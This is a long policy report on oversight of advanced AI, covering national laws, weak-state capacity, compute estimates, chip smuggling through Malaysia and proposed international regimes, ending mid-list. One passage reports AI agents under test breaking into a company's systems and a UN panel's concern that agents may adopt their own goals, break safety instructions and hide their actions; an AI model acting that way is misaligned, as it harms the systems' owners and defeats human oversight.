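The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed duties for developers. It covers general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm, but the provider can contest this. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

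The AI Office enforces these duties for the whole EU. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea's AI law has applied since January 2026. Its threshold for stricter duties is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and pose sufficiently severe risks (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore face the stricter duties in the EU but not in Korea.

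California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A similar law in New York is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires state officials to test models.

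In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company checks a sample of the service's answers for banned political content, discrimination and other problems, and officials review the results. The checks focus much more on the content users might see than on whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

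The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and opened for signature in September 2024. Each party must manage the risks of the AI that its public authorities use, give people a way to challenge violations of their rights, and set up independent oversight with enough expertise and resources. Governments can choose how to deal with private companies and can exempt national security. The convention has no inspectors, so the parties report on themselves. Schwab and colleagues note that it also has no separate duties for general-purpose models. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it, none of them African.

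### Five jobs for a national authority

The table shows the main jobs a government would need to do if it oversaw advanced AI alone, and who does them under the current rules.

| Job | What an authority needs | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model | Engineers, computing power and access to the model | Mostly the developer. The EU's AI Office may test models, and Britain's institute does so by agreement |
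| Read a developer's safety report | A few specialists who can spot what is missing | The AI Office. In California, anyone who reads the published plans |
| Inspect a data centre | A right of entry and a way to check what the chips have been doing | No authority does so routinely to check how a model was trained |
| Investigate an incident | Technical staff and the power to demand records | The EU and California receive reports from developers |
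| Enforce a penalty | Lawyers, and a company with something to lose in that country | The European Commission, California's attorney general and Chinese regulators |

Reading safety reports is probably the cheapest task for a low-capacity state. When a developer publishes a safety plan to satisfy California, an official in Ghana can read it for free. The official still needs enough training to notice, for example, that the plan describes tests but doesn't specify any result that would stop a release.

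Most states have no large AI data centre to inspect. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Talita Dias's brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites a study that found data centres suitable for training or running AI in only 33 countries. The other 160 or so UN members are in much the same position as states without a nuclear reactor.

AI incidents can reach any country with computer networks, and the records that explain them often belong to a developer somewhere else. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that an independent scientific panel set up by the UN concluded that the companies had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt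 goals of their own, break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If such an agent broke into a hospital in a third country, local investigators could examine the hospital's network, but they would need the developer's records to find out why the agent broke in.

### The UN panel, the institutes' network and the Manchester Compact

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts from all regions and published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report says that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

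The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for governments, companies and researchers. About 1,500 delegates were due at the first one in Geneva in July 2026, according to China's National Business Daily, and capacity-building was one of its four themes. The second will be in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Dialogue's co-chairs must first get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, in time for a UN review that September. The co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea, which has one of the few binding laws on AI models, and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. Governments still disagree about what international AI governance should cover and which institutions it needs. Neither the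 panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules.

Nine countries and the EU founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but they do not audit one another. Dias counts Kenya as the only developing country among them.

Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

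- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is still a proposal. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain would also be asking other countries for something its own law does not require. Its AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

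### Which states have an institute, and how much they spend

Schwab and colleagues found an AI safety institute or similar body in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the EU. The United States and China, which the study didn't cover, also have one. Not counting the EU, that makes twelve states, or about 6% of the UN's members, though other states outside the sample may have one. The study found none in the six African and Latin American countries it covered. One of these, Kenya, still belongs to the institutes' network.

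Dias gives the 2025 allocations for four of these bodies and the initial budgets for AI trust and safety in two developing countries.

| Jurisdiction | Allocation |
|---|---|
| United States | $82 million |
| Britain | $65 million |
| European Union | $51 million |
| Canada | $36.5 million |
| Brazil | about $7 million |
| India | about $2 million |

The first four budgets add up to about 26 times those of Brazil and India together, though the ratio is rough because the budgets do not all cover the same work. The gap matters because testing a model costs about the same in a poor country as in a rich one. Dias reports that renting the most powerful chips from Google's cloud service costs about $64,000 a month. A year's rental would cost $768,000, or 38% of India's allocation, not counting engineers' pay.

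A middle-income country could afford simpler tests. Researchers at Stanford University compared 30 language models on measures such as accuracy, bias and toxicity. They paid $38,001 for access to the commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of chip time on the others. But a country that repeated those tests would get results that Stanford has already published. The tests that poorer countries lack are often ones that nobody has written. For example, a widely used test of bias in English does not cover caste, so Indian researchers had to revise its questions, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures before they could start.

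Staff are harder to find than computers. Dias interviewed 20 specialists in Africa, Asia and Latin America, who described expensive training, few university courses and skilled people leaving for better-paid jobs in richer countries. Twenty interviews are too few to measure the shortage, but aviation authorities similarly lose trained inspectors to airlines.

Mohamed Shareef, a former minister responsible for technology in the Maldives, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data protection authorities, which regulate a related field, have between one and five technical staff in small island states. The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024.

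### Rules with little force behind them

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, ranging from Britain and Japan to Kenya and Peru, that have markets or influence that matter for AI but no frontier developer. They read 101 of these jurisdictions' laws, guidelines and strategies and found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI, only 22% of them in binding law. Ten of the twenty had no binding provision of their own in force, while the EU and Brazil together had more than half of the total.

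Most of the provisions on testing are weak. Of 136 provisions, 90 let organisations assess themselves, and most do not define what would count as failing. Only six are in binding law. The EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. The study is inconsistent about whether South Korea does too, but it found no other jurisdiction that does.

Rules on incident reporting are weaker still. Ten jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, and 19 of the 27 provisions on reporting set no consequence for failing to report. None of the 27 requires anyone to combine reports from different developers, so no authority would be responsible for noticing if the same fault appeared in three companies' models in five countries.

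Much of the shortfall is a matter of political will. Of the eleven evaluation bodies, only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Britain, Canada and Japan could presumably pass laws granting such powers. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada avoids general AI regulation because it prioritises commercialising the technology. Switzerland has no general AI law, which a reviewer attributed to its reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act.

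Two poorer states, Kenya and Nigeria, have drafted some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. Both bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Neither had passed by the end of July 2026. If either passes and its regulator has nobody who can judge an auditor, the law will be another reform that exists in form only.

The study compares legal texts and does not measure staff, budgets or what happens in practice. Its framework draws partly on EU law, which helps the EU rank first. The sample includes none of the UN's least developed countries, so the weakest states are probably in a worse position than these figures suggest.

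### Why small administrations can't copy the EU

In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein argues that the EU wrote its AI Act for countries that already have specialised regulators and assessment bodies. She leads AI work for the government of the Cayman Islands, which has 89,000 people and no AI regulator. Cayman is rich, so its difficulty comes from its small size rather than poverty.

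Many of the EU's own members missed the deadline for naming the authorities that will supervise high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Only eight of the 27 had designated a single point of contact when the EU agreed in May 2026 to delay the rules for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

A small country outside the EU that copied the Act would have more to do than any EU member, because it would have to both supervise high-risk systems and deal with the developers of general-purpose models. Estonia has to supervise high-risk systems at home, but the AI Office deals with those developers on its behalf.

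A small state would also have much less influence over developers than the EU does. A company can hardly leave the European market, but it can easily ignore one small state, whose contracts are "a rounding error" to a global supplier, according to Shareef. Dias adds that foreign governments have already threatened tariffs over the EU's rules, and that a government dependent on foreign aid could not easily withstand such pressure.

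Small states may benefit from the EU's rules without copying them. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far those rules reach. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra paperwork, so people elsewhere gain nothing. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more plausible for work done during training, such as teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, than for filters and monitoring, which a company can switch off in a particular country.

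For domestic problems, Deasey-Weinstein prefers to equip existing regulators. Cayman's financial regulator already supervises banks according to risk, and its ombudsman already handles cross-border complaints. The United Arab Emirates similarly relies on its central bank, whose AI guidance is not formally law, but a bank that ignores it could lose its licence. However, a financial regulator can reach only the firms it licenses, and its reporting rules may miss an AI failure that involves no fraud, data breach or interruption of service.

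Shareef thinks that small island states will never be able to audit frontier models alone, and wants regional bodies to share the work. He also suggests a minimum standard that a government can meet now and build on later. Two of the standard's five parts come with free software, so a regulator with three staff would not have to start from nothing. Pooling should suit AI testing even better than aviation, because testers can examine a model from anywhere, while aviation inspectors have to visit airlines. But as with the regional aviation bodies, a national government would still have to enforce the testers' recommendations.

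### What donors have promised

The largest promises are for access to AI. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, a target that depends on voluntary contributions. Current AI, a partnership that governments, foundations and companies launched at the 2025 Paris summit, started with $400 million and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years for AI in the public interest, including open data and software. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other donors announced £80 million for AI and development, mainly in Africa.

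Oversight would need only a small part of such sums. One percent of Guterres's target would be $30 million, more than three times what India and Brazil initially set aside for AI trust and safety. Donors to IMO's long-term projects gave maritime safety about 2% of their 2025 pledges, so even 1% for oversight is not certain.

Britain and China both offer expertise. Britain has said it will share its AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries, but the announcement included no money for this. The £500 million it did include is for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting British public services. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the Geneva meeting that developing countries generally lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, and that China was building that capacity through the UN. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of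 the speech gives no budget or number of people trained.

### Access, representation and harms at home

Many governments would not choose to spend this money on frontier risks. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues observe in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that many people in poorer countries see AI governance as part of using AI for development. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America used AI. Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by calling for more access for the billions who had none, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Dias writes that in the least developed countries, hunger and ethnic violence naturally take priority over testing AI.

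These governments have also had little say in the rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's code of conduct and the first AI safety summits. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them, and only seven countries took part in all of them.

The AI harms that concern low-capacity states are often local and already happening. Dias describes AI-driven hate speech and disinformation that fuelled violence in Myanmar, Sudan and Ethiopia, and criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use AI for fraud. Pacific island states worry about the environmental cost of AI and about who controls data in indigenous languages. A government with five technical staff can reasonably assign them to these problems, since it can do little about how a company in California trains its next model.

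Some of these local harms, however, come from the same weak oversight that would allow more serious ones. A fraud gang that uses AI to imitate relatives' voices can operate where the police cannot trace it, and its victims may live abroad. If the police learn to preserve digital evidence and get records from a foreign AI company, they can also use those skills after an AI-enabled attack on a power station. A central office that takes incident reports and a lawyer who can draft an enforceable order would also be useful in both cases.

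Better local oversight would help less when a model handles a local language badly or repeats caste prejudice, since a regulator can measure the problem but cannot retrain a foreign company's model. Representation matters more for these problems, because countries that help write the tests can get them to cover their own languages and local prejudices.

Work on local harms would not prepare a country to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Such tests require biologists, security clearances and the developer's cooperation, and few states will ever have all three. But even without these, a handful of well-trained officials could start to investigate fraud, read published safety plans and receive incident reports.

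## Which AI work could move to states that cannot oversee it?

A government with few or no AI officials endangers other countries only if risky AI work can reach its territory. Some of this work is much easier to move than the rest. Training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city, while anyone can download and run a published model.

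| Activity | What has to move | Who could stop it | Does a weak host matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Chips by the ten thousand, power, engineers, money | The developer's home government, chip makers, the host | A little now, more if anyone starts inspecting data centres |
| Smaller training runs and fine-tuning | A few servers, or nothing if the developer rents them | The cloud company | Hardly, while strong states allow the same work |
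| Running an open-weight model | A file | The original developer, before release | Mainly for catching people who misuse it |
| Reselling access to a closed model | Account details and payments | The developer, payment companies, police | Yes, because resellers need somewhere to do business |
| Passing chips to barred buyers | Crates of servers | Exporters and customs officers | Yes, but the host need not be poor |

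### How long it takes to train a model

Suppose that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used since 2022. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that developers get half of that speed. Then

training time in seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 0.5 × 10¹⁵)

Sixteen chips, which fit in two servers, do 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and reach 10²² operations in about 14.5 days.

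| Chips | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its best model in 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ operations. A thousand chips could repeat that training in a week.

The table covers only the final training run. A developer also needs chips for earlier experiments and for serving customers afterwards, so large companies own far more hardware than the table shows. But newer chips are several times faster than the H100, so a developer who has them needs fewer.

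Frontier models also take less compute than many outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of them used "considerably less" and adds that the figures include the reinforcement learning that follows initial training on text. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

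On our assumptions, a developer with 100,000 chips and the necessary expertise could therefore train a model like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases in about three weeks. That expertise is scarce, and a lack of it probably limits newcomers at least as much as a lack of chips does.

Using a model is getting cheaper too. Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, looked at five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, in mathematics, science and games of skill. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $10,000 of computing today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same trend as a fall of 47% a quarter since 2023.

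These are the costs of running models, not training them, so they don't show when a small group could train a frontier model. They do suggest that a small company or a criminal gang will soon be able to afford work that now requires a large budget.

### Where the large data centres are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the shares are rough. Other countries have much less, and most have no large AI data centre.

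Most low-capacity states lack the electricity to run the largest AI sites. A site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts day and night if each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts. In several of the poorest countries, the whole national grid delivers less than that.

So, as with nuclear power, countries able to host frontier training usually have engineers and officials too. Weak oversight is more likely in countries that have plenty of electricity and foreign investment but little experience of overseeing AI. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. On the same assumptions, that first stage would hold about 140,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in 16 days. The United Arab Emirates could easily pay for an AI regulator, as it did for a nuclear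 one.

### Could a frontier company leave the United States?

AI companies have argued against regulation on the grounds that they could move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the American president could easily stop them from leaving and probably would.

A company that wanted to escape American control would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. It could not simply rent computers abroad from Amazon or Microsoft, because the government has power over those companies too. The essay describes several ways to block the move:

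- AI chips fall under American export regulations, which the president can change without Congress. A company that takes its own chips abroad is exporting them.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners, after declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad.
- The company could not leave in secret. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, while a frontier company would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees.
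- If it left its chips behind, it would struggle to replace them. The government could press chip makers to refuse its orders, and any bank that wants American business would avoid it.

Redwood Research also expects politicians of both parties to support these measures, because they see AI leadership as a matter of national security. It thinks the US government would act even if the company wanted to move to an allied country, and notes that the government has pressed allies before over chip exports and sanctions on Iran.

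This is a convincing case against a whole company leaving suddenly, but a smaller group might manage with fewer chips. A company needs millions to serve its customers and run all its research. On Kaplan's figures, a group that already had the model and the expertise could train a successor with about 100,000, though it would still be hard to get that many out of the country unnoticed.

Model parameters would be the hardest part to stop from leaving the country. They fit on a few hard drives, and the American government has just dropped its only export classification for them, part of a rule it never enforced. The president could still try to use emergency powers, but the emergency powers act exempts "informational materials", and a company could argue that parameters qualify. American judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

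The argument also depends on what the president wants, since an administration that disliked a U.S. state's AI law might be glad to see a company build elsewhere. These powers control trade and do not require anyone to test a model, so keeping the companies in the United States does not ensure proper oversight.

### Growing abroad a little at a time

A company can shift its work abroad without announcing a move, because each new building would look like an ordinary investment. Suppose it has a million chips in the United States and 50,000 abroad, and each year its American total grows by half and its foreign total triples. After two years the foreign sites would have 450,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in five days. After three years the foreign share of its chips would have risen from 5% to 29%.

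Redwood Research expects a strong government reaction even to gradual moves abroad, but current American policy allows much of this expansion. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power at home. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States if the exporters report the sales.

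The US government would still control such a company. Its headquarters, investors and most of its staff would remain in the United States, and American export rules would still cover its chips, which it would need to replace every few years. Gradual growth therefore weakens Redwood Research's claim about where the computing will be, but not its claim about which government has power over the company.

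A state that hosts a data centre could also seize it, just as Russia kept hundreds of leased airliners after their foreign owners demanded them back. The state could probably run the chips for years without the manufacturer's help. It would need skilled engineers to train a frontier model on them, so the danger is mostly with ambitious and capable hosts.

The safety rules now in force apply to developers and products, so it matters less to them if a data centre is in a low-capacity state. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers a model sold in Europe wherever the developer trained it. The host state matters more for security, because thieves who get into a badly guarded data centre can copy a model's parameters. It would matter most if governments agreed to inspect data centres, because inspectors would need the host's permission to enter and help from someone there who knew which companies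 were using the chips.

We know of no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its training abroad to avoid safety rules. Companies usually choose sites based on access to electricity, land, funding and chips.

### Smaller training runs and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples, to change how it behaves or improve it at one kind of task. It normally takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. Somebody with sixteen chips can do a lot of fine-tuning, or train a small model from scratch. The chips cost about half a million dollars, and a customer can rent them by the hour from a cloud company in another country.

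Fine-tuning can make a model less safe as well as more useful. A developer may train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo much of that training once they have the parameters.

A weak host hardly matters here, because strong states allow the same work. A thousand chips would take eight months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and about six years to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in South Korean and Californian law. In the ten-state example, the lax state mattered because the other nine stopped 99% of attempts. If those nine allow the work, developers have no reason to go elsewhere.

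Where AI training happens could change quickly. If strong states required cloud companies to find out who their customers were and what they were training, a customer who wanted to avoid the questions could open an account with a company in another country the same afternoon, without shipping or building anything.

Requiring such checks everywhere would still not cover people who own their hardware. Two servers fit in an office cupboard and use about as much electricity as a few electric ovens. No government, however capable, looks for computers that small.

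### Open-weight models that anyone can run

Moving a published model takes little effort. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte, which a good office internet connection of one gigabit a second can download in a little over two hours. One server with eight recent chips has enough memory to run it, and smaller models need only a single chip or an ordinary laptop.

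The developer of an open-weight model can decide not to publish it, or can test before publication whether it could help people do serious harm. After publication, a website hosting the model can remove its copy, and a cloud company can close a customer's account, but neither can reach copies people have already saved. A home regulator's power over such a model therefore depends almost entirely on what the regulator does before release.

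Criminals are using these models. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a November post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes attacks the agency has seen since September by people using AI agents. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors have been affected. The attackers combine software that security professionals use to test their own defences with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

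According to the NCSC, AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses attackers exploit are not new. It also judges that AI gives a typical attacker no new capability. Most of the organisations that suffer have neglected basic precautions.

The post shows that strong states cannot keep AI misuse out by regulating the companies on their own territory. It does not show that weak states made the attacks possible, because an attacker can run an open model on a rented server in Germany or a home computer in Britain and the victim would see much the same thing.

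Weak jurisdictions matter more as a refuge for people who misuse AI models than as a place to keep the models. A gang needs somewhere to live, a way to cash its profits, and police who do not arrest it. It may also want a hosting company that ignores complaints from abroad, though rich countries have these too. If police in one country pursue such gangs, the members can move to another and download the same model there.

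Low-capacity states are also vulnerable to cyberattacks. A ministry or hospital with out-of-date software is an easier target for cheap automated attacks, and intruders can use its computers to attack other countries. Updating software and backing up data would probably do these states more good than a law on AI models, and would also help protect them against attackers who don't use AI.

### Selling access to somebody else's model

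A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Some companies resell this access legitimately. Others use stolen accounts, or accounts opened under false names, to sell access to people the developer would refuse.

The developer has much more control here than over a published model. It can check customers' identities, look for unusual patterns of use, and cut off anyone it suspects. Payment companies can refuse to process the reseller's payments. If the developer closes a reseller's accounts, the buyers lose access until they find another reseller.

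The reseller needs to register a company, open a bank account and stay out of court, which is easier in states where officials do not ask who owns a business. *Global Shell Games* showed that this is a problem in rich countries as well as tax havens.

When a developer blocks a whole country, customers who want to hide what they are doing can pay a little more to a reseller in an unblocked country, so the block mostly affects honest customers. Banks have the same problem with the FATF's lists.

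### Chips that pass through third countries

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chip diversion is the resale or shipment of such chips through a third country to a buyer barred from having them. The A. Q. Khan network sent centrifuge parts through Dubai in much the same way, and Malaysia has been linked to both the network and chip diversion.

In *Covert Compute*, a report for the American research group C4ADS, Mishel Kondi (2026) looked for diverted Nvidia chips in trade data and Chinese government records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China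 between 2023 and 2025.

The average shipment was worth $268,000, enough to buy about nine chips, or roughly one server, at the universities' prices. All 50 shipments together would be about 440 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in 52 days. But Kondi counted only records that named the chips, and smugglers have good reason to label them as something else.

Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI found signs of a much larger trade by comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. We would expect such a gap if exporters hid the goods from Malaysian customs but had no reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

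At $30,000 a chip, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 105,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in 22 days. This is only a guess at the scale, because servers contain other expensive parts and some servers may have held no restricted chips. Customs offices can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when one records where a server was made and the other where it was sent. Still, the gap is about 240 times the value of the shipments that Kondi could document.

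Other evidence suggests that restricted chips do reach Chinese developers. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers detected traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models. The traces can't show whether the developer smuggled the chips into China or used them in another country. The trade may also extend to Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that offer restricted chips to Russian buyers through Hong Kong warehouses, though an offer is weaker evidence than a delivery. One of these companies says it has obtained restricted chips from Malaysia.

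### What Malaysia and Singapore can do about it

Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from the United States, and has since enforced the requirement. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026; price in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes an October case in which servers labelled as electric components were being shipped from one Asian country to another.

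Prosecutors have also charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, as is common, together they would hold about 7,300, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in a month.

These cases do not involve states too poor to enforce a rule. Singapore has one of the world's most capable civil services, and Malaysia has found smuggled servers when it has looked for them. Smugglers probably use such countries because their busy airports, large data centres and many legitimate server imports make a few falsely labelled shipments hard to spot. AI servers bound for South Sudan would be much more conspicuous.

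Capacity still matters in a narrower sense, because customs officers must be able to tell an ordinary server from one that needs a permit, and must have time to open the boxes. Malaysia's government also has to be willing to enforce the restriction, an American policy it did not choose, much as Gabon did not choose the Western sanctions on Russian oil. It has to weigh the goodwill of the United States against the business that chips and data centres bring.

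### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use chips abroad instead of smuggling them into China. Chinese companies train their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). They send the training data out and get the finished model back over the internet, so neither passes through customs.

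This is the clearest case so far of AI work moving to avoid a rule, although the rule concerns exports and national security rather than AI safety. It shows that developers will train large models abroad if they cannot get what they need at home.

The November 2026 American rule is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. A chip that does 10¹⁵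 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips.

On our assumptions, 750 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in a month but would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁶. The limit would therefore stop frontier training but still allow fine-tuning. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten linked buildings. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

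Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will also watch for host governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy. Malaysia and Thailand want American chips, so they have a strong reason to cooperate, as Thailand had when ICAO's warning kept its airlines out of Japan and South Korea.

Companies may go further than the rule requires. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia stopped these shipments while it and its partners worked out how to comply. Banks similarly go beyond what the FATF's grey list requires. Nvidia's halt also harms well-run data centres in the four countries because of evasion by others.

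Identifying the customer is the hard part. A data centre in Johor might rent its chips to a company registered in Singapore whose owners live in Beijing. Kondi's third case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that press reports describe as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. It imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, which would be about 150,000 chips at $30,000 each. Kondi found a complicated group of owners who may have ties to China, but this does not establish that anybody broke the law.

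The American rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, but they can rely only on the records that exist. A host government could help by keeping an accurate public register of who really owns each company and penalising false entries. This takes clerks and lawyers rather than AI specialists, though many rich countries also do it badly.

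## Which proposed AI regimes would hold up against this record?

Several researchers have designed international regimes for advanced AI, borrowing from the bodies that regulate aviation, shipping, nuclear material and banking. Three of these are detailed enough to test against this record. One would certify national regulators, one would allow advanced chips to be sold only to states with approved regulation, and one would have the United States and China cap AI training everywhere. A fourth approach would put the duties on developers, cloud providers and chip makers, wherever their customers are.

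No government has adopted any of the three designs, so we can test them only by comparing them with older regimes. For each, we need to know what a low-capacity state would have to do itself, what pressure would remain if it didn't, and how similar arrangements have worked.

### Certifying governments rather than companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to carry out jurisdictional certification, which means certifying that a state's regulation of AI meets an international minimum. The IAIO would leave that state to supervise individual companies, and it would not cover military or intelligence systems. It would check both that a state had put the standards into law and that it could reliably enforce them, much as the FATF rates laws and results separately.

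The standards might require each state to license three things:

- any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, whose developer would have to describe the data, hardware and training procedure to the regulator in advance
- any company that trains such models, which would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before
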